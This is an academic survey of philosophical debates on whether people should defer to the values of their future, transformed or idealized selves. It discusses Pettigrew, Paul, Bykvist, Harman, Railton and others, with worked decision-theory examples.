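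The desirability rule assumes only that the adviser has desires, which makes it the easiest of the three rules to state and the hardest to justify. Suppose Nora learns that Lucy wants the picnic to degree 3. This gives Nora a reason to want it to that degree only if she thinks Lucy's desires are a good guide to how good things are, or to how much Nora herself would want them if she knew more. Lucy can estimate either of these quantities, well or badly, and Nora could defer to that estimate directly.

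## Can your future values be an expert for your present ones?

Suppose Nora values a dry picnic at 10 now and knows that by Friday she will value it at only 8, though she will learn nothing new about picnics before then. She can't treat her Friday value like a forecast, because it reflects no new information. It isn't obvious whether her Friday value should affect what she wants today.

Some cases of this kind are easy. In an example from Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), Erik's pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety, so he should keep his money. Fernando's case is harder. His scheme offers to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires, and he can't reverse the decision. He would like to do this now,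 but he knows he will prefer to give the money to his children after he retires.

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) distinguishes attitudes that are conditional on their own persistence from those that aren't, which helps to separate the two cases. Erik wants the rides only if he will still enjoy them, so his present desire already depends on his later one. Ideals usually aren't conditional in this way. Bykvist wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he will by then have become dishonest and lazy. If Fernando's concern for charity is an ideal, learning that he will lose it gives him no immediate reason to drop it.

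### Preference change in decision theory

Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, observed that a person's concept of the good at one time may conflict radically with her concept of it at another, which makes it hard to say what a prudent life would be for her. Most decision theorists, however, assumed that preferences stay fixed. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, argue that even fundamental preferences, the ones on which a person's other preferences rest, can change. Someone may stop wanting a philosophy career because she learns something about the job, but she may also just stop caring about what drew her to it.

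Defenders of fixed preferences can try to redescribe an apparent change in preference as a constant preference in new circumstances. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty and the train to the rollercoaster at ninety. Perhaps she has always preferred whatever gives her most physical pleasure, and only her body has changed. That is plausible for rides, but it isn't clear what single preference a person has kept if she would rather spend her time with friends, then adopts a child and comes to prefer looking after the child.

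She could instead ask which preferences she would prefer to have. Pettigrew objects that adopting may change her answer to that too. Before adopting, she may be glad that she puts her friends first, and afterwards she may be glad that she doesn't.

The usual requirements of consistency don't settle which preferences are better either. If Lane prefers Bowie to Britney and Britney to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must revise another preference too, or her preferences will run in a circle. But several revisions would restore consistency, and her old and new rankings may both be consistent.

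### Values as estimates of one true utility

Pettigrew examines a view on which the later self could be an expert after all. On this view, which he calls the One True Utility Solution, a single utility function gives the objectively correct value of every outcome, and people are unsure which function it is. He cites the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood as defending something like it. Write C_a for a person's credences on the supposition that she performs act a. Her own utility for the outcome of doing a in state of the world s is then

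u(a, s) = the sum, over all candidate functions OU, of C_a(OU is the true one) × OU(a, s).

A change in her values is therefore a change in her beliefs about value. Some new parents describe it that way, saying that holding their baby taught them how important family is. If one counts the true function as part of each outcome, the proposal is a version of Broome's thesis about expected goodness, so Lewis's proof doesn't refute it.

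Pettigrew then uses two principles. The first is a form of the Reflection Principle. If P₁ to Pₙ are all the credences a person might have at some later time, then for every act a and every proposition X,

C_a(X) = the sum, over all i, of C_a(her later credences are Pᵢ) × Pᵢ,a(X).

As before, her present credence in X must equal her expected later credence in X, but X may now be a claim about which utility function is true. The second is the Independence Principle. Supposing she performs any given act, learning which utility function is true would not change her credence in any state of the world.

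From these Pettigrew proves that

V(a) = the sum, over all i, of C_a(her later credences are Pᵢ) × Vᵢ(a),

where Vᵢ(a) is how desirable a would be by the credences Pᵢ. (The proof also needs the later credences to satisfy the Independence Principle.) This resembles Arntzenius's Desire Reflection, extended to people whose values change. But the weights here are her credences on the supposition that she does a, so Mary obeys the equation in Newcomb's problem. She values one-boxing at 9 now, and on the supposition that she takes one box she also expects to value it at 9 after she looks.

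Pettigrew's example is Effie, who is twenty and deciding whether to join the army. She gives equal credence to two utility functions. On one, a soldier's life is worth 9, and on the other it is worth 1, while a civilian life is worth 5 on both. Both options are therefore worth 5 to her. By thirty she will be 90% confident of one function or the other, and she thinks each equally likely, whether or not she enlists. She will then value soldiering at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Those average 5, so Effie gets the same answer from her present values as from the later values she expects. (Pettigrew's manuscript also gives 8.2 and 1.8 for the civilian life, which doesn't fit the utilities he assigns, but the average is again 5.)

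### Later values that are no improvement

Fernando doesn't fit this pattern. He knows which way his opinions about charity and family will move, so he violates the Reflection Principle. If the principle has no exceptions, it requires him to give up his present view at once. Pettigrew compares this with deferring to the beliefs you will have on magic mushrooms, a case similar to the LSQ example.

He therefore considers the Weak Reflection Principle, which has the same equation but applies only if the person knows that her later credences will be rational and that she will have acquired them from her present ones by a rational process. Both conditions fail in the mushroom case. Pettigrew thinks most people would also regard Fernando's change as irrational, in which case Fernando should decide by his present values and give to charity.

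Pettigrew's description of Fernando doesn't establish that the shift in his values is irrational, however. People who come to care more about their children's inheritance aren't obviously reasoning badly. Calling the shift irrational may only express Fernando's present disagreement with it. If people could dismiss any later values they disliked, they would never have to defer to them.

The more serious objection concerns people who don't think their later values are irrational. Fernando's partner, Franklin, can give 10% of his pension to health charities, to educational charities or to neither. He now ranks health first and education second, but he knows that by retirement he will have swapped them, as many of his relatives have. He thinks that both rankings, and the change between them, are reasonable. The Weak Reflection Principle requires him to adopt the later ranking now, yet it seems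 rational for him to keep his current one.

This objection depends on permissivism, the view that the same evidence can support more than one rational opinion. Pettigrew argues that the objection also applies to ordinary beliefs. Suppose your evidence permits any credence between 0.44 and 0.47 that the stock market will crash this month. Your credence is 0.45, and you know it will drift up to 0.46 over the next two hours without your learning anything. You seem rational throughout, but you violate even the weak principle. The example doesn't refute Briggs's Qualified Reflection, which applies only to people who are certain they will update by conditionalizing. If you conditionalized without learning anything new, your credence would stay at 0.45.

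If only one response to the evidence is ever rational, Franklin is wrong to call both rankings reasonable. But few people would accept that there is exactly one rational opinion about how much better health charities are than educational ones.

### Later approval as evidence

Pettigrew calls someone who believes in one true utility function an objectivist. He concludes that an objectivist should treat a later self's opinion as evidence and ask how reliable it is. Simply adopting that opinion is right only in special cases, such as when the later self has done nothing but conditionalize on new evidence.

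He illustrates this with a case by Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec. Ten people with the same evidence each judge whether a hypothesis is true. Nine of them always judge correctly and one incorrectly, and nobody can predict who will be the odd one out. You judge it true, so you are 90% confident. Now you ask one of the others at random. If she agrees with you, you must both be in the majority, and your credence should rise to 1. If she disagrees, your credence should fall to 0.5, because the chance that you are in the majority and happen to ask the odd one out is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, and the chance that you are the odd one out is also 0.1. Pettigrew suggests imagining that the other nine people are your own future selves. You should not simply copy a future self's credence of 90% or 10% in the hypothesis.

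The same reasoning applies to the thought "I'll be glad I did it". In another of Pettigrew's examples, Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she would not exchange them for any other. She would be glad she hadn't waited, but she should obviously wait. Her gladness would come from her bond with the child, and she would form such a bond whether or not conceiving now was the better choice.

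A calculation shows how little this kind of approval can count for. Suppose Nora is considering adopting a child, and her credence that adopting would be better by the true utility function is 0.4. She thinks she would come to approve of having adopted with probability 0.95 if it were better and 0.9 if it were not. On learning that she would approve, her credence should become

(0.95 × 0.4) / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.41.

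Almost everyone who adopts ends up approving, whether or not adopting was better, so her approval is only weak evidence that it was. Pettigrew's 2021 paper retells a case from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein in which a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get someone to adopt. By the time he finds out, he loves the child and is happy that the government did it, but this doesn't make its methods acceptable.

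### Too many facts about value

Pettigrew ultimately rejects the One True Utility Solution for a different reason. He accepts some objective facts about value, such as that destroying the world is worse than scratching a finger. But the solution also requires objective facts about whether self-direction is better than conformity, whether physics is better than playing in a band, and exactly how much better, which he finds extremely implausible.

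Someone could hold that only some comparisons have a correct answer. Nora's later self might then be an expert on, for example, whether cruelty is worse than boredom, but not on how a day with friends compares with a day with a child. Pettigrew notes that a more liberal objectivism would have to give up representing a person's values with a single utility function. The equation for V(a) would no longer apply as it stands.

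### Giving each self a vote

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of her past, present and future selves, and asks how that group should decide. He thinks the group can use the present self's credences, once she has taken account of what she knows about the other selves' opinions. All the selves are trying to get at the truth, so the others can't complain that she has ignored them. Utilities are different if they don't aim at any objective truth, because a self whose values played no part in the group's decision could reasonably call it unfair.

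The group's utility for an outcome w is therefore a weighted average of the utilities that the selves in that outcome assign to it:

u_G(w) = the sum, over all selves i, of αᵢ × uᵢ(w),

where each weight αᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1. The person then chooses the option with the highest expected utility by her present credences and u_G. Pettigrew allows the weights to differ from one outcome to another.

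Suppose adopting a child is worth 4 to Nora by her present values and 9 by the values she would have as a parent. Not adopting is worth 6 to her now and would still be worth 6 later, because her values would not change if she didn't adopt. This example ignores her past selves.

| | Present values | Later values | Equal weights | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |
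| Do not adopt | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

She should adopt if the weights are equal, but not if her present self gets 0.8 and her later self 0.2. The two options tie when her present self's weight is 0.6. As a parent she might value the childless life at only 1, but that number doesn't enter the calculation, because she never becomes a parent if she doesn't adopt.

An objectivist could also arrive at 6.5. If Nora thought her present and later values were equally likely to be correct, and that both measured value on one scale, she would expect adopting to be worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9. The objectivist's 0.5 is a credence, which she should change when she learns that one self is more reliable, whereas Pettigrew's 0.5 is a share of the decision. Evidence of reliability has no bearing on that share if there are no correct values to be reliable about. Deborah's love for her child is poor evidence about which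 choice is better, but Pettigrew's average still gives it weight.

Averaging also gives a different result when selves agree. In the room of ten people, two opinions of 90% together justified certainty, but a weighted average can never exceed its highest input, however many selves agree on it. A past self usually has less information than the present one, so she would seldom qualify as an expert, but an average can still include her. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, reports that Pettigrew would give weight to past selves when we are justly benefiting from their sacrifices.

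Pettigrew concedes that his method can give different answers depending on how finely outcomes are described. He illustrates the problem with two friends deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. Maura would value the biopic at 3 and the drama at −5, Noni the reverse, and each is 75% confident that the film is the kind she likes. Each therefore expects 1 from going and 0 from staying at home. If they average their utilities for "seeing *Washington*", they should go. If they average their utilities for each kind of film, going is worth −1 either way, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes finely enough to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about.

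### Who sets the weights

Nora's decision depends entirely on whether her present self's weight is above or below 0.6. Burri points out that the rational part of Pettigrew's theory requires only that the weights add up to one, so it can justify Fernando's choice whether he gives to charity or not. Burri grants that the theory can still serve as a check, since a decision that no weights could justify would be worth reconsidering.

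Pettigrew also thinks it reasonable, though not rationally required, that we usually give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to us, sharing more of our memories and values. This favours Fernando's present wish to give to charity. Burri replies with the example of Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She would now like to spend 10% of her pension on quirky portraits, but knows that when she retires she will prefer to give it to charity. If closeness determines the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable for Fernanda to give her later self more weight because that self's values are morally better. Pettigrew's framework allows this, but Burri thinks this flexibility shows how little guidance the framework gives, and doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more.

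Fernanda's case also shows how voting and expertise differ. Weights based on closeness favour the selves who agree with her now. If her later values are an improvement, the self she could learn most from may be the one whose values differ most from hers, but that self would get a small vote. If she gives her later self more weight because its values are better, she is relying on a judgment about which values are better, and Pettigrew introduced the average to avoid needing a complete set of facts about which are better.

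Even when the weights are agreed, they can't be used to combine the selves' utilities until those utilities are on a common scale, and Omar's and Lucy's were not. Pettigrew acknowledges that some philosophers doubt whether even one person's selves have comparable utilities, and he devotes a chapter to ways of matching their scales. The objectivist has the same problem, because the candidates for the one true utility function must also share a scale.

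### Preferring the life you did not choose

Bykvist describes a person for whom asking the later self seems useless. You are considering marriage. If you marry, you will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, think that yours falls short, and prefer being unmarried. If you stay unmarried, your standards will be lower and you will prefer being married. Bykvist also discusses the case in *Prudence for changing selves* (2006). To keep it simple, he assumes that you would have the same attitudes throughout each life. With positive numbers for lives you favour and negative numbers for lives you don't, one version is:

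| If you are | Your attitude to being married | Your attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Unmarried | 8 | 6 |

Suppose that whichever of two options you choose, your later self will wish you had chosen the other. Then you can't follow your later self's advice, because following it would lead that self to prefer the other option.

Bykvist answers that your attitude to a life counts only if you hold it while living that life. The 8 is your attitude to marriage when you're single, and the 0 is your attitude to single life when you're married, so neither counts. That leaves −2 for marriage and 6 for staying single, so you should stay single. Pettigrew's equation for V(a) would give the same result if your later attitudes were rational estimates of the true value, because it also evaluates each option by the attitudes you would have after choosing it.

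This deference is limited, because you trust your later self about the life she leads but not about how it compares with the one she gave up. Bykvist argues that we need this restriction even when your possible later selves agree about which life they prefer. Suppose that if you married, you would be neutral about married life, at 0, and rate single life at −2. If you stayed single, you would rate married life at 8 and single life at 6, as before. You would prefer marriage whichever life you led, so marriage seems better for you. But you would favour the life you led only if you stayed single, so the single life seems better for you. Bykvist concludes that we should give up the idea that a person's preferences between two lives determine which is better for her.

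In Nora's case, Bykvist's rule compares the 9 she would feel as a parent with the 6 she would feel otherwise, and favours adopting. In effect, it gives no weight to the 4 she feels now. Pettigrew objects that a similar view pays too little attention to our present selves, and would always favour changing our values if we could then get more of what we came to value. So a person might have reason to take on whatever values are easiest to satisfy. Bykvist can answer that he is asking only which life is better for the person who lives it, and that people may care about other things, as Fernando does about charity. But to use either his rule or Pettigrew's average, Nora has to know the 9 before she adopts.

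## Should you trust the values a transformative experience would give you?

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that Nora can't know the 9. In Paul's terms, having a first child is a transformative experience. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches you what something is like and nothing else could have. It is *personally* transformative if it changes who you are, for example by replacing your core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is epistemically transformative, but it doesn't change most people's values. For most people, having a child is transformative in both ways.

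Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with an imagined case in which you have one chance to become a vampire and can't change back. Your friends have already done it. They tell you that they love it but can't explain to a human what it is like.

To follow Reflection, you need to understand the claim your later credence is about and have some reason to think your later self is better placed to judge it. If an experience is epistemically transformative, you may not understand the claim, because you can't grasp what the vampires are so enthusiastic about. If it is personally transformative, you may have no reason to trust the vampires' judgment, because they may be enthusiastic only because becoming vampires changed what they like.

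### Choosing an outcome you cannot imagine

*What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) starts from the way many people decide whether to have a child. They picture what it would be like for them and compare that with a life without children. Paul writes about having a child of one's own but believes a version of the argument also applies to adoption.

Paul compares people without children to a neuroscientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. The neuroscientist knows all the science of colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Until she leaves, she doesn't know what it is like to see red. Paul adds that she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening, or how intense the feeling will be, so she has no basis for assigning it a value. According to Paul, a person without children likewise can't assign a value to being a parent, and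 calculating expected utility requires at least a rough value for each outcome. If she decides by picturing what parenthood would be like, her decision is not rational, whichever way she decides, and she would be right only by luck.

Some decision rules don't need probabilities. For example, a cautious person can pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she still needs to know how bad each option's worst outcome is. Paul imagines a visitor to Australia choosing between marmalade and Vegemite. The visitor could list "it tastes delicious" and "it tastes disgusting" as separate outcomes, but she wouldn't know how delicious or how disgusting.

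The argument covers only choices that depend on what an outcome will be like, so you could rationally try Vegemite for a large enough payment. Paul also thinks you can rationally choose an experience for the sake of "revelation", because you can know in advance whether you want to discover who you would become. In *Choosing to be changed*, McQueen (2017) objects that this leaves out the commitments a person already has. For example, Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can ask what her values and her role as a doctor give her reason to do, whatever it would be like to be there. Neither choosing for revelation nor choosing from existing commitments requires her to consult her later self.

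### Being unsure of your own utilities

Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, proposes treating your own utilities as one more thing you are uncertain about. Suppose for now that Nora's values won't change, and that she thinks being a parent would be worth either 9 or 2 to her. She reads a survey of a large random sample of people like her, in which 70% assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. If she has no other evidence, her credence that it would be worth 9 should be 0.7. She should expect adopting to be worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9, which is more than the 6 she assigns to not adopting. She can work this out without imagining being a parent, using only a list of possible utilities and some evidence about which is right.

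Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) also argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can estimate the value of epistemically transformative experiences. Paul doubts that anyone can reasonably narrow down the possible values of having a child. Pettigrew's method assumes that a "high" utility in the survey means about 9 on Nora's scale. A better survey would ask parents to compare parenthood with things Nora already knows, such as a demanding job or a close friendship.

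Paul's main answer appeals to authenticity, the idea that we want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves". Paul compares relying on statistics about others to obeying a moral code whose values you haven't made your own. In the 2015 paper, Paul imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy. She decides against having one only because the evidence suggests that it would probably lower her well-being. Paul finds it bizarre that her own feelings play no part in the decision.

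Pettigrew replies that a person is alienated from her decision if she uses someone else's utilities, whereas Nora uses the survey to learn about her own. She would abandon the 0.7 if she learned that the people surveyed had drastically different utilities from hers in every other area of life, which she wouldn't do if she were simply following the majority. This is a good reply, and it extends to Sally, whose lifelong wish for a child is also evidence if people with such a wish are usually happier as parents. Paul thinks nobody has data detailed enough to tell whether they would be among the happier parents. That may be true, but it is an objection to the available evidence, not to the method.

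### Claims the present self cannot state

In a footnote, Paul suggests that you can't even grasp the content of "Vegemite tastes disgusting" until you have tasted it. This raises a problem for credences as well as utilities. Reflection constrains your credence in a claim only if you already have a credence in it. Suppose A is a claim that Nora could understand only as a parent. She now has no credence in A at all, not even a low or vague one, so Reflection doesn't apply. Pettigrew's equation for V(a) has a similar problem, because it sums over all the credences she might have later, and she can't list those that involve A.

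Models of growing awareness describe how credences should change when a person starts to consider new possibilities. Conditionalizing can't do this, since it only rules possibilities out. One well-known rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between credences in the old possibilities fixed. Suppose Nora thinks being a parent would bring either contentment, with credence 0.6, or misery, with credence 0.4. Later she recognises a third possibility, an anxious devotion that is neither, and gives it 0.5. Under the rule, her credence in contentment should fall to 0.3 and in misery to 0.2, keeping the ratio at three to two.

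Sometimes the ratio should change. Once Nora understands anxious devotion, she may realise that many parents who had sounded miserable to her were describing it. Her credence in misery should then fall by more than the rule allows. The rule also applies only after she has thought of the new possibility, so she can't use it to decide how much credence to set aside for possibilities she hasn't thought of, or how much they would be worth. She could add "something I haven't thought of" to her list, but she would need other people's reports to give it a utility.

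However, Nora may not need to understand the new possibilities. Let G be how good it would be for her to adopt. Total Trust requires both Nora and her later self to have estimates of G, but Nora doesn't need to understand how her later self made her estimate, just as she can follow the forecaster without being able to read a pressure chart. But both estimates have to be of the same quantity. If becoming a parent changes what Nora cares about, her later self may be estimating something else.

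### Being glad later

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, you should prefer something now if you reasonably expect that you will reasonably prefer it in the future and that you won't be in a worse position to judge it then.

Harman's counterexample, which Pettigrew adapted for Deborah's case, is a fourteen-year-old girl who has decided to conceive a child. Like Deborah, she knows she will be glad of her choice, but she should prefer to wait. In another example, parents choose not to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. They know that deafness will shape the person their child becomes, and that they will love that person and be glad of their choice. Harman thinks they should still prefer the implant. She grants that this is controversial, but to refute the principle she needs only the weaker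 claim that they aren't required to prefer going without it.

Harman rejects the reply, which a defender of the principle could make, that love distorts the later preferences. The young mother can accept that things would have been better overall if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer the world that has her child in it. She differs from her younger self because she now loves someone, not because she has new information or is a better or worse judge. Harman adds that beliefs aim at the truth whenever a person holds them, but reasonable preferences don't always aim at what is best. That is why a rule like Reflection could hold for beliefs and fail for preferences.

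One could also use the example against Reflection for beliefs. The mother will reasonably believe that it is reasonable to prefer having conceived, and the girl shouldn't believe this. Harman answers that the mother is entitled to believe only that the preference is reasonable for her once she is a mother, which the girl can already believe.

Two of the rules for deferring about values also lead to different choices in this example. The mother and the girl can have the same estimate of how good it was to conceive at fourteen, although their desires differ. The girl will wait if she defers to the mother's estimate, but she will conceive if she adopts the mother's desire.

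Harman notes that the girl would be glad either way, because if she waited she would later love a different child. Harman also argues against picking whichever option one would be *more* glad to have chosen, using the case of a mother of four who is only just making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. The mother shouldn't have the child, even though she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable if she had it, and would be only mildly glad of her choice if she didn't.

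Harman accepts some reasoning of this kind. For example, she wonders whether to work on a paper or go to a movie, realises that she will be glad if she works, and concludes that she should. This is good reasoning because what would make her glad is that working was the better choice. Suppose her credence that working is better is 0.5, and that she would be glad with probability 0.9 if it were better and 0.2 if it were not. Learning that she would be glad should raise her credence to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82. Nora's later approval of adopting was much weaker evidence, because she would almost certainly approve whether or not adopting was the better choice. According to Harman, the things that can undermine such reasoning include misleading evidence, attachment to someone, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

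### Aspiring to a value

Harman's fourteen-year-old need not think that her present values are defective, but some people do think this of their own. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls the process of trying to acquire a value "aspiration". For example, a student might take a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music, which she doesn't yet value for its own sake as its admirers do. She may have to motivate herself with something she already wants, such as a good grade, but she would be disappointed if that were all she got out of the class. Callard calls such reasons "proleptic". They anticipate a value that the student only partly grasps, and she knows that they fall short of the reasons she hopes to have later.

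The student therefore already treats her later self as a better judge of music. Callard also argues that people usually acquire values gradually, not in a single leap into the unknown, and that each step gives them a better idea of what they are aiming for. This partly answers Paul, since a person can learn an instrument for a year, or foster a child, and then reconsider. She can't become a vampire temporarily, however.

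However, admiring your later self doesn't make her an expert. A cult recruit may also believe that his present values are defective and that he is slowly learning to see what matters.

### When risk is part of the value

If Nora decides to rely on what she learns about her possible later utilities, she still needs a way to measure them. The standard method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses gambles. The best outcome gets a utility of 10 and the worst gets 0. If Nora has no preference between getting some other outcome for sure and a gamble with a 75% chance of the best outcome and a 25% chance of the worst, that other outcome has a utility of 7.5.

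Randell argues in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (2023) that this method gives the wrong answer for some transformative experiences, because risk is part of what makes them valuable. Mountaineering without danger would be a different activity. A new teacher risks becoming as jaded as her colleagues, and she can be proud of still caring about her students partly because she might have stopped. Under the standard method, a chance is valuable only because it might lead to some good. Randell rejects that assumption, and therefore Pettigrew's use of the method to put a person's selves on a common scale.

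A defender could include the risk in the description of the outcome, such as "still caring after a 30% risk of becoming jaded". But measuring the value of that outcome means offering it as a prize in a gamble with different odds, and it isn't clear that it would still be the same outcome. The objection matters only to the extent that people value the risk itself, and many prospective parents would probably be happy to do without it.

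### Nudges and later approval

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" for a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. They proposed testing a nudge's legitimacy by asking whether the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein later objected that a nudge can change the values people use to judge it, as in their case of the man whose government manipulated him into adopting a child.

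Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, first considers requiring that the person would approve both before and after. This blocks the nudge if he wanted to remain childless, but it fails in a case that Pettigrew calls Unhappy Parent. Here a person slightly prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, but adopting makes him value his life far less. Pettigrew therefore applies the before-and-after test to a weighted average of the person's utilities at different times, the same method he uses for individual choices. In this table, the present self has a weight of 3/4 and the later self 1/4:

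| | Happy Parent: childless life | Happy Parent: life as a parent | Unhappy Parent: childless life | Unhappy Parent: life as a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | 12 | 8 | 120 | 128 |
| After adopting | 4 | 128 | 8 | 12 |
| Weighted average | 12 | 38 | 120 | 99 |

The averages for childless life use only the "before" values, because the person's values wouldn't change if they didn't adopt. Pettigrew concludes that the government may nudge the first person to adopt but not the second.

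The verdict on Happy Parent is hard to accept. The 128 measures an attachment that the nudge would create, and this person's present self would need about 97% of the weight to outweigh it. By this test, the more strongly an experience makes people approve of it, the easier it is to justify pushing them into it. If vampires approved strongly enough of being vampires, the test could justify nudging humans to become vampires too. Pettigrew allows people to give very little weight to a self they find alien, and no weight to values they find morally abhorrent. If they haven't set any weights, he would require strong evidence that they would choose weights that favoured the nudge. Otherwise, he thinks, the government would be shaping its citizens' goals.

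### Knowing more or wanting differently

Before deferring to a later self, you can ask whether she knows more than you do or only wants something different. One way to tell is to check whether her judgment of what is better has changed, or only her preference. Harman's young mother can agree with her younger self about what would have been better, so she gives her younger self no reason to conceive. By contrast, someone who has tasted Vegemite knows more about what it is like than someone who hasn't.

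A later self can also matter without being an expert. Erik should go by his later tastes about theme parks because his later self would take the trip, not because that self knows better. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* contrasts a case like this with another in which you expect your political views to become illiberal over the next twenty years, and you can choose now what your country's immigration policy will be then. The post recommends a liberal policy because you regard your later values as incorrect.

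That advice seems right if you would merely drift into the new view, but it would also prevent you from learning anything from your later self about what is objectively valuable. Suppose your views would change partly because you had seen how various policies worked. You could ask what you would think if you learned the same facts but kept your present values. If you would still favour a liberal policy, your later self's extra knowledge gives you no reason to change your mind.

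This check is least useful for transformative experiences, where the knowledge and the new values arrive together. Harman imagines someone who expects that joining the Army Reserves will lead her to value toughness and respect for authority, which she doesn't value now. Harman thinks this expectation is no reason to enlist, though she admits that treating it as one is less obviously a mistake in this case. The recruit might learn what these traits are worth, or she might just become attached to the traits she has. Nora's later self would both learn what being a parent is like and come to love a particular child. Nora can trust her later self about what being a parent is like without adopting the preference that comes from loving that child.

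It would help to hear from people who had the experience but don't share the resulting values, such as former soldiers who no longer admire military life or parents who regret having children. Their judgments can't simply be a product of those values. There are no such witnesses in the vampire case, because vampires never change back.

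## Is an idealized self a better expert about your values than any actual one?

Nora's possible later selves are all flawed experts, because the experiences that taught them something also changed what they care about. Many philosophers have therefore turned to an idealized self that nobody will ever become, the person you would be if you had full information and reasoned without mistakes.

### The fully informed adviser

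Peter Railton gave an influential account of this kind in his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his body, mind, history and circumstances. He calls the result A+. On his account, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position.

In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealized self, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel, and that milk would make things worse. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help. He would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

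Jeffrey's work on probability suggested the idea to Railton, who compares it with a question about radioactive decay. Suppose someone who knew all the relevant physics would have a credence of 1/5 that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. The physical facts explain her credence, and her credence doesn't make the chance 1/5. Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body and surroundings similarly explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. That would make Lonnie-Plus an expert in the ordinary sense, because he is right about something that doesn't depend on his opinion.

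Lewis defended a related view in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. His ideal conditions demand less than Railton's. Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) that Lewis required completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis's definition is consistent with his proof against Desire-as-Belief because it doesn't equate anyone's present desires with her credences.

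### Smith's claim about coherence

Smith (1989) proposed a similar theory of moral rightness, and in *The Moral Problem* (1994) he connected such theories with what people want now. Suppose Nora believes that her fully rational self would want her to visit her mother, but she has no desire to go. Smith argued that this is incoherent. It is like believing that any rational person with your evidence would expect rain, but not expecting rain yourself.

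To state this as a rule for deference, write V⁺(A) for how strongly Nora's ideal self would want her to do A. Then

V(A | V⁺(A) = x) = x.

This is the desirability rule with Nora's ideal self in the friend's place. Smith's claim covers people who are sure what their ideal selves would want, and the rule extends it to people who aren't. If Nora's ideal self shares her utilities and knows the weather, that self would want the picnic for Nora to degree 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. Nora's credence in a dry day is 0.7, so she should want the picnic to degree 7.

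The strength of the ideal self's desires matters, not just which option she would prefer. Suppose a dry day is only 50% likely, and Nora could also go for a walk that is worth 10 to her in the rain and 0 in the dry. Her ideal self would recommend the picnic if it is dry and the walk if it rains, but never a day at home. But a day at home is worth 6 for certain, and Nora expects only 5 from either outing, so she should stay at home even though she is sure her ideal self would prefer to go out.

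Nora's desire for A also cannot equal her credence that her ideal self would want A, because Lewis's proof rules that out whatever "good" means.

The rule describes an expert only if the ideal self is rational. Nora may be certain that if a cult had recruited her, she would want her present self to join too. She can still coherently not want to join, because she doesn't think the recruit judges better than she does. Her ideal self must differ from her only in knowing more and making fewer mistakes, by her own understanding of a mistake. Briggs similarly required later selves to conditionalize on true evidence.

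### Following advice and copying an example

Railton asks what A+ would want A to want, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because their situations differ. A+ presumably doesn't want more information, since he already has it all, so if A copied him, A would stop learning. Nora's ideal self has no use for a barometer, but she would want Nora to check one. A perfectly rational Ulysses could listen to the Sirens without ropes because the song wouldn't sway him, but he would still want the actual Ulysses to have himself tied to the mast.

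V⁺(A) therefore has to take account of everything about the actual person, including her ignorance and weaknesses. Railton admits that A+ may find it psychologically impossible to set aside his own desires when he does this, and compares the problem to a measurement that disturbs what it measures.

Rosati (1995) objected that an ideal adviser may not care about the same things as the person she advises. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathise with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them. If the person has no empathy herself, she may not care what such an adviser wants. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether ordinary people would care what their ideal advisers want.

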